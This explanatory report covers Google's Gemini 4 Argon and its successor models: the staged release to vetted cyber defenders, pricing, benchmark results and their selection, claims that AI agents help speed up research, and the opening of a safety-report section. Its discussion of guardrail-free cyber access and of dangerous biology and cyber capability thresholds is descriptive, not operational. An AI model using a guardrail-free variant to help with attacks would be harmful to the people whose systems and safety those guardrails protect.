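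The index's steady trend has limits as evidence. If each gain is harder to achieve than the last, progress might have slowed without AI's help, so AI could have contributed a lot even though the trend stayed straight. One score above the trend also cannot separate the effect of extra chips from that of better tools. Google was also assessing itself, whereas an independent evaluator, METR, estimated a speed-up at Anthropic.

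### Does Kavukcuoglu's interview contradict the safety report?

In the interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credited self-improvement for the recent leap in the laboratory's abilities and for its faster releases. According to The News International's summary, he called it a major factor. He appeared to be saying that AI had sped up the laboratory's work, although the laboratory had reported at most seven weeks earlier that AI had not significantly done so.

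Part of the conflict comes from the term "self-improvement". On Google DeepMind's own podcast ten days earlier, Kavukcuoglu had said that the laboratory was still far from a full cycle of self-improvement, in which AI would develop new generations without human help, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). It did have AI agents that controlled part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models. Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, describes these agents as planning and evaluating experiments themselves. Kavukcuoglu most likely meant this sort of help when he credited self-improvement in the Financial Times. Google had also acknowledged such help in October, when it reported that some parts of research were being automated.

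His explanation also covered models other than Argon. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the 36 days from 13 October to 18 November, and Argon, the subject of the safety report, was the first. AI may have helped more with the other three, for instance by running the many experiments needed to adapt one model for different prices and speeds. A company can also release models more often without its best model improving any faster, and Google's index tracks capability, not the number of releases.

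In October, Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to computing power and organisational investment. If the "leap" Kavukcuoglu had in mind includes Argon, he gave a different main cause. The two causes overlap a little, since agents now decide how to use some of the computing power, but Google hasn't disclosed how much of it they control or how much of the improvement comes from automated research.

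For Argon, the safety report deserves more weight than Kavukcuoglu's statement. It rests on measurements over several months, while he gave no figures. Companies also have a commercial reason to talk up self-improvement. Efrati reported in August, in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*, that Jasjeet Sekhon, the laboratory's chief strategy officer, had called it a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending on AI. In a safety report, a company presumably has the opposite incentive, because a finding of rapid acceleration would invite demands for stronger safeguards.

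Kavukcuoglu may still prove right about the later models. Testing this would require an updated internal index that includes Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, with enough detail on computing power to tell whether anything else has made the line steeper.

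## The two-stage release of Argon and the Gemini 4 models that followed

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on Wednesday 30 September. Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that it went first to members of the Fairwind Program, Google's scheme for vetted security defenders. For the next 13 days, no one else outside the company could use it. Kavukcuoglu's announcement said only that the model was "rolling out soon" for everyone else. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that paying API customers and subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's top plan, were next in line. Google gave no date for a general launch, and had good reason not to after missing its public deadline for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

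Google made Argon generally available on Tuesday 13 October. Some reprints of the wire story give the launch day as Wednesday, which was the day of the announcement.

### A head start for security defenders

A model that can find software flaws and show how to exploit them helps both attackers and defenders, but attackers have the easier job. They may need only one unpatched flaw to break in, while defenders have to find as many as they can, write fixes and get them installed. If both sides received the model on the same day, attackers would probably benefit first.

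Google responded by letting defenders start early. Flynn (2026), its vice president for security and privacy, called this a "vital adaptation window" in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, the post that launched Fairwind on 2 September (Riley gives 3 September). The program began with a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which partners could run inside CodeMender, Google's harness for finding flaws and writing and checking fixes. Google gave priority to governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power networks, and makers of widely used software, whose fixes can reach millions of people at once. More than 650 organisations were taking part at launch. Members include the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

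Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page states that Google checks the background of every organisation that applies, including its security history and record of ethical conduct. Only a partner's internal security, incident response or penetration testing teams (which try to break into systems with the owner's permission) may use the model. Partners must track which employees use it and how, and they may not share or resell it. Permitted work includes simulating attacks, taking software apart to see how it works and analysing malware, but only for defence or academic research.

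Much of that work looks like an attack, so for these users Google removed Argon's cyber guardrails, the safeguards that stop a model from helping with hacking. A defender often has to prove that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will give it priority, and an ordinary model may refuse to help. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) and *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) both led with this unrestricted access. Kovacs also reported Google's statement that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide.

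Thirteen days is a short head start. Flynn wrote that CodeMender could produce a verified patch in minutes where manual work took weeks, but organisations still have to test and install each patch, and a hospital can't restart its systems at any time. The 650 organisations are also only a small part of those that run vulnerable software. The scheme makes most sense for software makers, since they can also protect customers who aren't part of Fairwind.

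Defenders also kept an advantage after 13 October. That day, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* listed two models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive. The public got the first, with guardrails, while a version without them continued as a separate product. Google also said it was adding hundreds of partners to Fairwind. If the public version's guardrails hold, defenders' lasting advantage in capability probably matters more than their two-week head start.

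The first stage also gave Google more time, since it announced Argon before it considered the model ready for the public. According to Riley, the company said on 30 September that it was still strengthening safeguards against the use of Argon for cyberattacks or weapons development. Kavukcuoglu wrote that releasing capabilities at this level "requires a phased approach".

### The government's early access

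Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for accessing models before release. Riley describes this in a single sentence, which leaves unclear which agency had access to Argon, for how long, what it tested or whether Google changed anything as a result.

Because the process was voluntary, Google could presumably have released Argon without taking part, so it shouldn't be read as a licence or an official approval. It is also separate from Fairwind, whose members can include government agencies and use the model to protect their own networks. Pre-release access is presumably meant to let officials find out what a model can do before the public has it.

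Nothing in the reporting suggests that officials set the 13 October date. Chinese media reported talks with the government in connection with Gemini 3.5 Pro, and those talks may have been part of the same process, but that is a guess.

### Who got Argon on 13 October

Google's web page for the release bears the title "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone". Among consumers, though, it meant only subscribers to AI Pro and AI Ultra, two of Google's paid plans. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a summary of Kavukcuoglu's post, lists the ways to use it:

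- Developers and businesses could reach the model through the API, in Google AI Studio and on the Gemini platform for companies.
- AI Ultra subscribers could use it in Antigravity, Google's platform for writing software with agents.
- AI Ultra and AI Pro subscribers could use it in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of Google Search.

Google also offered 10,000 scientists six free months of its highest level of Antigravity use. Google's developer changelog lists Argon as "generally available" from that date, the company's term for a finished product rather than a preview. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the February flagship, was released as a preview and is still listed as one on Google Cloud's price list.

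### What a million tokens of output is for

Argon's most unusual feature is its output limit of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, almost 16 times the limit of earlier Gemini models. The higher limit is useful mainly for code and for the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which also counts as output. It lets an agent rewrite a large program with fewer restarts. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the agent has to stop, save its work and start a new response many times, and each time it may lose track of an earlier decision.

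It doesn't guarantee that the model will still be doing good work at the end, and long responses have practical drawbacks. A response that used the full million tokens would have cost $10 in output at Argon's introductory price and would cost $20 now. It would also take a long time, so the connection might fail before it finished. Since 13 November, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* has warned that customers whose response runs past 32,000 tokens pay for the tokens they can retrieve even if the request times out.

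### Google's examples of use

Google published a long list of things people had done with Argon. Google reported all of the results below, most of which came from its own staff, and it chose ones that went well.

The largest software example involves Chromium, the open-source code behind the Chrome browser. Chromium has about 40 million lines of code, some 6 million of them in one old folder where the handling of webpages had become entangled with other functions. The Chrome team used Argon to separate the two, and Google said this took weeks instead of months. Chrome should now be able to move a live webpage between tabs, side panels and windows without reloading it, which would also eliminate one category of crashes. A model with a high output limit should suit this kind of job because the changes span many files and have to be consistent with one another. The time saved is hard to judge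 because nobody did the same job without Argon.

Google also reported that engineers who used Argon in Antigravity increased their "agentic code submissions", meaning code changes made with agents, by more than 35%. This figure may overstate the increase in work done, because a team can submit more changes by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, and some of the increase may be work that engineers used to do by hand. Rollbacks, where engineers undo a change because it caused trouble, fell by nearly a third. This is more encouraging, because rollbacks would probably have risen if agents had simply been producing more bad code.

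Riley says Google teams are also using Argon's agents to translate C and C++ code into Rust, a programming language that rules out many of the memory errors behind security flaws. The largest of these projects, at more than 800,000 lines, concerns Zircon, the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system. In a video decoder called libgav1, the agents rewrote 32,000 lines of speed-critical code, and the decoder now runs 2.7 times as fast as an earlier Rust version, with identical video output. This is better evidence than most, because identical output is a strict test of whether the new code works, though the speed-up over the original C++ may be smaller. Riley also describes a project in which agents searched for wasted memory across Google's data centres and freed more than 300 tebibytes, about 330 trillion bytes.

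The main scientific example is enzyme design. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and Google's scientists used Argon to design new serine esterases, a family that breaks a common type of chemical bond. Five of the new designs worked as catalysts in laboratory tests. This is a real result because catalysis can be tested directly, but it would be more informative with the number of designs that failed and a comparison of the five with natural enzymes.

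Some of the other examples came from work with outsiders. Researchers at Gamow Labs used Argon to locate a rearranged chromosome that routine software had missed for years. A Google team working with the physicist Matt Landreman found a wider class of counterexamples to Grad's conjecture, a proposition about magnetic fields, which fusion researchers can use to test their simulation codes. The security company Wiz used the model to find a gap that put sensitive government data at risk. In a robotics test, Argon built a simulation of cornhole, a beanbag-throwing game, from a video of a person playing it. A humanoid robot then sank seven throws in a row.

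### The price, worked through

Argon cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens until 30 November, after which the price doubled. At the introductory price, a fairly large job with 200,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens cost $0.40 for input (0.2 × $2) and $0.50 for output (0.05 × $10), or $0.90 in total. The table gives the same calculation for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the three Gemini 4 models that Google released in November.

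| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon and Carbon, to 30 November | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.90 |
| Argon and Carbon, from 1 December | $4.00 | $20.00 | $1.80 |
| Neon | $3.00 | $15.00 | $1.35 |
| Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | $0.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $4.50 |

Output costs five times as much as input for all these models, so Argon cost a fifth as much as Astra at first and two fifths as much from December, whatever the mix of input and output. The December ratio is a fairer measure of Google's position because the introductory price was a promotion that lasted seven weeks. That introductory price was slightly below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which costs $2 for input and $12 for output on requests of ordinary length.

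These ratios hold only when both models use the same number of tokens. Google bills reasoning as output, so a model that reasons longer costs more even if its final answer isn't longer. Suppose both models process the same 200,000 input tokens, but Argon needs more output to finish the job. At the December price, Argon could produce 185,000 output tokens, 3.7 times as many as Astra, before its bill matched Astra's $4.50. At the introductory price, it could have produced 410,000. These are large margins, but agents' token use on hard tasks can differ by that much.

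Failed attempts also add to the cost. If a model succeeds at the example job in only half of its attempts, each success costs an average of $3.60 instead of $1.80, and someone also has to spend time noticing the failures.

Google takes 95% off the price of input it has stored from an earlier request, which lowers the bill for agents because they send much of the same text to the model at every step. If 150,000 of the 200,000 input tokens qualified, the job would cost $1.23 in December instead of $1.80. Google also charges half price for work that can wait and 80% extra for priority service. A company can find out which model is cheaper by running both on a sample of its own work and dividing each bill by the number of jobs done properly.

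According to Google Cloud, the introductory promotion gave customers credits worth half of what they had spent, but it excluded the Cyber Permissive models, the version without guardrails for security defenders.

### Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon

Argon was Google's top model for only four weeks. On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Carbon as "our strongest model", with particular strengths in cybersecurity and long, multi-step tasks. Google again released the model first to trusted defenders (The Culled Criterion, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense*, 2026). It opened Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). The 13-day wait was the same as Argon's. Google may have settled on roughly two weeks as its standard head start for defenders, though two cases are too few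 to be sure.

Hydrogen followed on 12 November. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called it a "daily driver for agentic workflows", meaning a fast, inexpensive model for routine work with agents. It fills the role Flash had in earlier generations, but costs twice the current promotional price of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers can try it free, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's own notes. *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Google has since made Hydrogen available in Search worldwide, so it is probably the Gemini 4 model that most people will come across.

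Neon came out on 18 November and is priced between the other two. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) described it as offering "frontier-level intelligence" for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. In its notes for developers, Google stresses how quickly Neon completes whole tasks in software, office work and science. Google released both Hydrogen and Neon to the public on the day each was announced, without a separate period for defenders.

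Google describes Carbon as the strongest of the family, calling it "our most capable reasoning model" in its notes of 10 November. Carbon is also the most expensive of the three, and Impress Watch's *「Gemini 4 Neon」公開 Carbonに次ぐ性能で他社最上位に迫る新モデル* (2026) ranked Neon second to it.

Google DeepMind's comparison tables make the order of Neon and Carbon less clear. Neon is half a point ahead on the Vals Index. Their Artificial Analysis scores come from slightly different versions of the index, but Neon beats Claude Opus 5.5 by two points in its table, and Carbon beats it by one in its own. Carbon does better on a test of long computer tasks. These gaps are too small to rank the models confidently. Neon costs a quarter less per token, so many customers will have little reason to pay for Carbon unless their work is unusually long or difficult.

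Google deprecated Argon on 1 December, the day its full price took effect. From 15 December, nine weeks after Argon's general release, Google will send all API requests for Argon to Carbon. Carbon is a stronger model with the same token prices, but Google warns in its notes that Carbon can use more thinking tokens on complex tasks. Some customers will therefore get slower responses and higher bills without changing anything themselves.

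## How good Argon is: Google's chart and outside tests

When Google released Argon on 13 October, it published a table comparing the model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The table covered 19 benchmarks, with the best score on each in bold. According to Actu Alt Plus' *Gemini 4 Argon benchmark* (2026), Argon's score was in bold on 14 of them, but on only two of the four coding tests. Reuters also counted two for coding.

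The main results were as follows.

| Test | What the model has to do | Argon | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | Finance, coding, legal and tax work | 68.9% | 67.0% (Opus 5.5) |
| Harvey's legal test | Work for lawyers | 19.6% | 6.7% |
| GraphWalks | Trace links through a text of up to a million tokens | 84.2% | 71.8% (Astra) |
| DeepSWE | Turn a short request into a working code change | 77.9% | 74.2% |
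| Vibe Code Bench | Build a working application from a description | 91.9% | 90.3% |
| FrontierSWE | Complete long software projects | 55.0% | 65.5% (Astra) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks by typing commands to a computer | 57.4% | 66.4% (Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Do the same for scientific research | 57.6% | 68.1% (Astra) |

Argon, which Google had presented first of all as a model for coding, narrowly won the two coding tests and lost the other two by about ten points each. That put it third on Google's own figures, with an average of 70.6% over the four tests, behind Opus 5.5 at 73.3% and Astra at 71.9%. The average is only a rough guide, partly because the best models already score over 90% on Vibe Code Bench, so their scores on that test can't differ much.

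Argon did much better on office work, winning all four tests with an average of 51.3% against 43.0% for Opus 5.5. At least 3.2 points of that lead come from the test by Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, where Argon beat every rival by at least 12.9 points. In science, Argon won LABBench 2, which covers biology research, and RiemannBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, but Astra had the best average.

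### Why the counts of wins differ

Outlets credit Argon with 12, 13 or 14 wins out of 18 or 19 rows. Most of the disagreement is over how to count a tie. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit written by an AI system, found Argon ahead of everyone in 13 rows, tied with a rival in one and behind in five. Actu Alt Plus got 14, evidently by counting the tie as a win.

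The tied row is probably CWE-bench, which tests repairing security flaws. Argon and Astra both scored 68% on it. 智东西's *谷歌反击！Gemini 4 Argon性能比肩Astra，成本仅60%* (2026) reported that tie on 1 October, from the results Google published with its announcement. Any count made before 13 October must refer to those September results, which may not have covered the same list of tests. They are the most likely source of the figure of 12.

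According to The Stochastic Parrot, Mashable counted 18 results, with Argon scoring highest in 14 and trailing in five. These add up to 19, so Mashable's total was probably one row short.

### Google as tester and editor

The Stochastic Parrot found that Google ran the tests behind Argon's score in ten of the 19 rows. All the large laboratories do this, and it isn't cheating, but a company can keep adjusting the settings until its own model's score stops rising, and it has less reason to do the same for a competitor's model.

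Terminal-Bench 4.0 shows how much such choices can matter. In October, Google's table had Opus 5.5 nine points ahead of Argon. By late November, Google DeepMind had switched to figures from Artificial Analysis, which runs every model itself, and the lead was down to 2.5 points, 59.6% to 57.1%. Argon's score had hardly changed, but Opus 5.5's had dropped by almost seven points, most likely because of different settings. Google's original table had therefore used the figure more favorable to its rival.

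The choice of rows probably made a bigger difference. In its November table, Google added Gemini 4 Carbon, by then its flagship, and kept Argon and the same three rivals. The scores for Argon, Astra and Opus 5.5 were:

| Test | What it covers | Argon | Astra | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Index v5.0 | Composite index | 50 | 57 | 58 |
| Vals Index v2.2 | Composite index | 69.2% | 65.0% | 70.2% |
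| FrontierSWE 2 | Long software projects | 55.0% | 65.5% | 62.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 57.1% | 59.1% | 59.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks on a computer | 69.0% | 73.1% | 71.6% |
| OSWorld-2.1 | Operating a computer | 74.7% | 80.9% | 87.2% |
| AutomationBench | Routine work across business software | 51.3% | 41.4% | 42.5% |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Running a simulated vending business (final balance) | $13,718 | $15,515 | $9,235 |
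| Chartography | Reading charts | 71.6% | 71.0% | 66.3% |
| Blueprint-Bench 2 | Drawing floor plans from photographs | 54.4% | 49.7% | 51.2% |
| GraphWalks | Very long texts | 84.2% | 71.8% | 66.8% |
| RiemannBench | Hard mathematics | 76.0% | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific research | 52.9% | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| CWE-bench | Repairing security flaws | 68.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% |

The full table also has two tests of exploiting security flaws, on which Argon scored slightly below Astra, and a coding test with no Argon score. Excluding Carbon, Argon leads its three rivals in five of the 16 rows where it has a score, ties in one and trails in ten. Six weeks earlier, it had led the same rivals in 13 of 19.

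Google had a new model to promote, and it dropped several tests that Argon had won, including DeepSWE, Vibe Code Bench and Harvey's legal test. Some of the remaining tests had new versions. Argon itself had not become worse in those six weeks. The number of wins depends at least as much on Google's list of tests as on Argon, so the individual scores are more useful.

Google also chose which models to compare with Argon, and it left out Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had come out just before Argon's announcement and was ahead of Argon on some outside tests. The omission was understandable in September, but Google had two more weeks to add Sonnet 5.5 before the October table.

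### The Artificial Analysis index

Argon's score on this index is a weighted average of ten tests, which Artificial Analysis lists in *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*. Several had the model work as an agent on office tasks, and the others covered coding, physics, general knowledge and reasoning over long documents. The firm tested Argon at "high", the most thorough reasoning setting Google offered.

Artificial Analysis published its results on 30 September, under a headline calling Google one of the top three laboratories again.

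| | Argon | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 53 | 53 | 52 |
| Cost per task | $1.99 | $3.26 | about $0.74 |
| Output tokens per task | 62,000 | 27,000 | not given |
| Knowledge test: correct answers | 50% | 63% | not given |
| Knowledge test: hallucination rate | 15% | 51% | 54% |
| Knowledge test: overall score | 42 | 43 | 42 |

According to 智东西, Claude Fable 5.1 also scored 53, and only Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 scored higher. A user comment in GYIBB's *Gemini 4 Argon Review (2026)*, an automated digest of online opinion, puts Opus 5.5 at 54 on its "high" setting. Opus 5.5 may have scored higher on "max", the setting Artificial Analysis used when it compared the two models on Terminal-Bench.

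The firm's page for Argon ranks it eighth of 223, which looks worse than third or joint third. The rank is probably lower because the page counts each reasoning setting of a model as a separate entry, so one rival can take several places.

A one-point gap on an index like this is too small to mean much. Argon was at least close to the best public models, and this result came from a tester that Google didn't control.

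### What a task costs

Artificial Analysis calculates the cost per task by adding up what a model's input, reasoning and answers would cost at the developer's prices, dividing by the number of tasks and applying the same weights as in the index. At its introductory price, Argon cost about 60% as much per task as Astra. At the full price, which Google began to charge in December, it costs $3.98 per task, or 1.2 times as much as Astra.

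Argon cost more per task than Astra even though its full token prices are only two fifths of Astra's. Part of the reason is that Argon produced 2.3 times as many output tokens, but at full price its 62,000 tokens still cost less ($1.24) than Astra's 27,000 ($1.35). The remaining $2.74 for Argon and $1.91 for Astra must be mostly input. Argon therefore seems to have processed much more input per task, probably because it took more turns, each of which included the earlier conversation.

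GPT-6.1 Sol was a cheaper alternative than Astra and scored one point less than Argon. It cost well under half as much as Argon at Google's promotional price, and less than a fifth as much at the full price. Opus 5.5 on its "high" setting cost about $1.82 per task, according to the comment in GYIBB. Argon was competitive on cost in October, but it was not the best value near the top of the index.

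### What a 15% hallucination rate means

Argon's most striking result was its hallucination rate, the lowest of any model that scored 45 or more on the index. The figure comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which a model may decline to answer. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers.

For every 100 questions, Argon answers 50 correctly. It gets 15% of the other 50 wrong, which is seven or eight, and declines to answer the remaining 42 or so. Astra answers 63 correctly, gets about 19 wrong and declines 18. When Argon gives an answer, it is wrong about 13% of the time, compared with 23% for Astra.

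The overall score on this test runs from -100 to 100. It rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, so Argon's 50% correct minus its 7% or 8% wrong gives roughly the 42 in the table. The two models score almost the same because Astra gives more correct answers but also guesses wrong more often. Which is better depends on the work. A lawyer checking citations would probably prefer Argon, since a false citation can do more harm than a missing one, while someone looking for ideas may not mind a few errors.

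Argon's accuracy was also five points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but this doesn't show that Argon had learned less. A larger model is normally expected to know more facts, so Google may have trained Argon to hold back answers it was unsure of, including some that would have been right.

### Office work, tax returns and public votes

The agent tests within the index mostly support Google's claims about office work. Argon came first on AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of a test of routine work in business software, scoring 78% against Sonnet 5.5's 71%. Google's table used a different version, on which every model scored much lower, but Argon led its rivals by nearly nine points there too. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Argon scored 57%, up from about 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and came fourth behind Sonnet 5.5 (64%), Opus 5.5 (60%) and Astra (59%).

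Argon's results were more mixed on AA-Briefcase, a test of longer office assignments. Graders check each piece of work against a list of requirements, and head-to-head comparisons produce separate ratings for analysis and presentation. Argon met 65% of the requirements, the highest share Artificial Analysis had recorded. But the firm described Argon's analysis rating of 1576 as comparatively low, and its presentation rating was well below that, at 1308.

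The other important outside result is the Vals Index, which is run by the company Vals AI. The Stochastic Parrot reported Argon in first place with 68.90, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 67.04. Actu Alt Plus gives the 67.0 to Opus 5.5 instead (see the first table above). The two Claude models may have scored almost the same, or one of the articles may have mixed them up. Argon leads by 1.9 points in both accounts. But Opus 5.5 was a point ahead of Argon on the version of the index that Google used in November.

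Argon did poorly on a narrower test of professional work. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, an agent has to go through a client's records, notice tax issues the client may have missed and prepare reliable work. An attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria. Argon came ninth, passing 3.2% of the time, compared with 10.8% for Sonnet 5.5, 9.2% for Opus 5.5 and 4.8% for Astra. All of these scores are low, and Argon's is close to Astra's. The gap between Argon and the Claude models is harder to dismiss, especially because Argon led the Vals Index, which also includes tax work.

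Public arenas rate models by votes instead of answer keys. On Arena, a visitor enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Argon's early Arena rankings were first for text and ninth for web development. 智东西 reports a text rating of 1525 and a combined price of $8 per million tokens, which matches Argon's full price if three quarters of the tokens are input.

Votes are good evidence of what people like but weaker evidence of whether an answer is correct, because most voters won't check, and a typical request is much shorter than the jobs Google had in mind for Argon. In web development, though, a voter can see at once whether a page works, so Argon's ninth place there is a bad sign.

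### Missing results from METR, Epoch AI and ARC Prize

Three well-known testers, METR, Epoch AI and ARC Prize, appear to have published no score for Argon. METR measures the length of tasks a model can finish, based on how long a skilled person would need. Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index with a range for each score, and ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar environments.

METR's measurement would be the most useful of these for Argon, because Google built the model for long tasks and Argon's weakest coding results came on some of the longest ones. ARC-AGI-3 would show how well Argon solves problems unlike those in its training. The lack of an Epoch entry also makes it harder to tell whether the small gaps on other indexes are due to chance.

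### FrontierCode and the code a maintainer would accept

The coding company Cognition did test Argon, but didn't publish the results until 27 October. Its benchmark, FrontierCode, measures whether a software project's maintainer, the person in charge of it, would accept the model's change. This is a higher standard than whether the code works, because a maintainer may reject a working change that ignores the project's conventions or fixes a bug in one place but leaves it in another.

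Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that more than 20 experienced open-source developers created the tasks from projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. They also wrote criteria for judging solutions, and a solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code, there are 43% more blocking criteria, and the instructions are less explicit, more like those a colleague would give.

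| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |

Argon was about six points behind Astra on the older version and more than 16 behind on the new one. Cognition sells coding agents, and its own model, SWE-2, is in the table. But SWE-2 lost even more than Argon did, so Cognition is very unlikely to have designed the test to favor its own model.

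Artificial Analysis also added the new version to its index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests for version 5.0.1, including FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench Science, neither of which was in September's version. Argon trails Astra by a wide margin on both, which partly explains why the two models tied at 53 in September but Argon scored 50 to Astra's 57 on version 5.0 in Google's November table. The firm also dropped three tests and moved to harder versions of others, so the new tests may not account for the whole gap. The September tie was a fair result, but it depended on a set of tests that was less demanding for coding agents.

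### Are Google's models better at tests than at work?

Some users call Google's models "benchmaxxed", meaning tuned to score well on benchmarks at the expense of ordinary use. The complaint is older than Argon, but some Google employees lent it support on the day of the announcement. According to 智东西, Bloomberg reported that some employees found Gemini 4 impressive on industry benchmarks but not always as good in real work, and that it struggled with some coding tasks. *Gemini 4 Argon devuelve a Google a la pelea por la IA* (Corpas, 2026) also mentions doubts among employees.

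These employees' accounts are the best evidence for the complaint, because the employees could use Argon before almost anyone else. But they are unnamed, nobody has said how many there are, and staff at any laboratory will find tasks that their model does badly. Their doubts about coding do match Argon's losses in Google's own table.

The online comments are much weaker evidence. GYIBB's digest found that 25% of 77 user comments and videos were positive and 35% were negative. It quotes the view that Google's models are "good at benchmarks but kinda slop in practice". The digest dates from 4 October, when only Google's staff and selected partners could use Argon, so most of the commenters must have been judging Google's earlier models or repeating what they had heard.

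The complaint is hard to assess partly because it can mean two things. Google may train its models on material close to the tests, so that scores overstate their ability. Or most tests may be a poor match for real work because they spell out everything the model should do. In that case, scores would overstate the ability of every company's models, and would overstate Google's more than some others'.

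FrontierCode supports the second reading. Argon did much worse when the instructions left more unsaid, but so did the five models from companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic, and Argon rose from fifth to fourth among the eight models in the table. If Google had trained for tests more than other companies, Argon would probably have fallen further than its peers on new tasks, but it kept a larger share of its score than four of them. The AA-Briefcase results also support this reading, since Argon was best at meeting listed requirements and less good at qualities that are harder to list.

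Argon also came first for text on Arena, where people judge models without knowing which is which. Google's product page has praise from companies that tried Argon on their own work. Box measured a 14% improvement in accuracy over Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's February model, and Roboflow ranked Argon first at detecting objects in images. But Google chose which customers to quote, and Box's result does not show that Argon beats Astra or Opus 5.5.

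The complaint seems right about some coding and professional tasks, but the claim that Google tuned Argon to the tests is unproven. A blind trial could settle most of the dispute. A software company could assign each of its next few hundred requests at random to Argon, Astra or Opus 5.5 in the same harness, and have its engineers review the results without knowing which model wrote them. It would then compare how many changes the engineers accepted and how long they spent on corrections. If Argon ranked clearly lower in this trial than on DeepSWE, the complaint would hold for coding. Checking whether Google had trained for the tests would also require old and new tasks of equal difficulty. If Argon's results dropped more on the new tasks than its rivals' did, that would be evidence that Google had.

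### Where Argon stood in mid-October

When the public got access to Argon, it was among the best few models overall. It was strongest in office work and very long texts and weaker in hard coding, where both OpenAI and Anthropic sold better models. It ranked as follows on the main tests available at the time.

| Test | Source of the result | Argon's position |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Index | Artificial Analysis | Level with Astra and Fable 5.1, behind Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 |
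| Vals Index | Vals AI | First, by 1.9 points |
| AutomationBench-AA | Artificial Analysis | First, by 7 points |
| AA-Omniscience | Artificial Analysis | About level with Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, with a far lower hallucination rate |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Artificial Analysis | Fourth, 7 points behind Sonnet 5.5 |
| Arena, text | Public votes | First |
| Arena, web development | Public votes | Ninth |
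| GraphWalks | Google's table | First, by 12.4 points |
| DeepSWE | Google's table | First, by 3.7 points |
| Vibe Code Bench | Google's table | First, by 1.6 points |
| FrontierSWE | Google's table | 10.5 points behind Astra |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Google's table | 10.5 points behind Astra |

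## What Google's safety report found

Some of the skills that made Argon useful also made it more dangerous. A model that can repair security flaws can also find them, and one that can design a working enzyme may be able to help someone use biology to do serious harm. Google assessed these risks in its October safety report on Argon, which is more than 90 pages long. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on the day of the public release, describes the safeguards more briefly.

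Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the company's critical levels for biology and cybersecurity. It released the model anyway, relying on safeguards to keep the risk down. Whether that was reasonable depends mostly on how good the safeguards are, because a model at a critical level could, by definition, pose a severe risk without them.

### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

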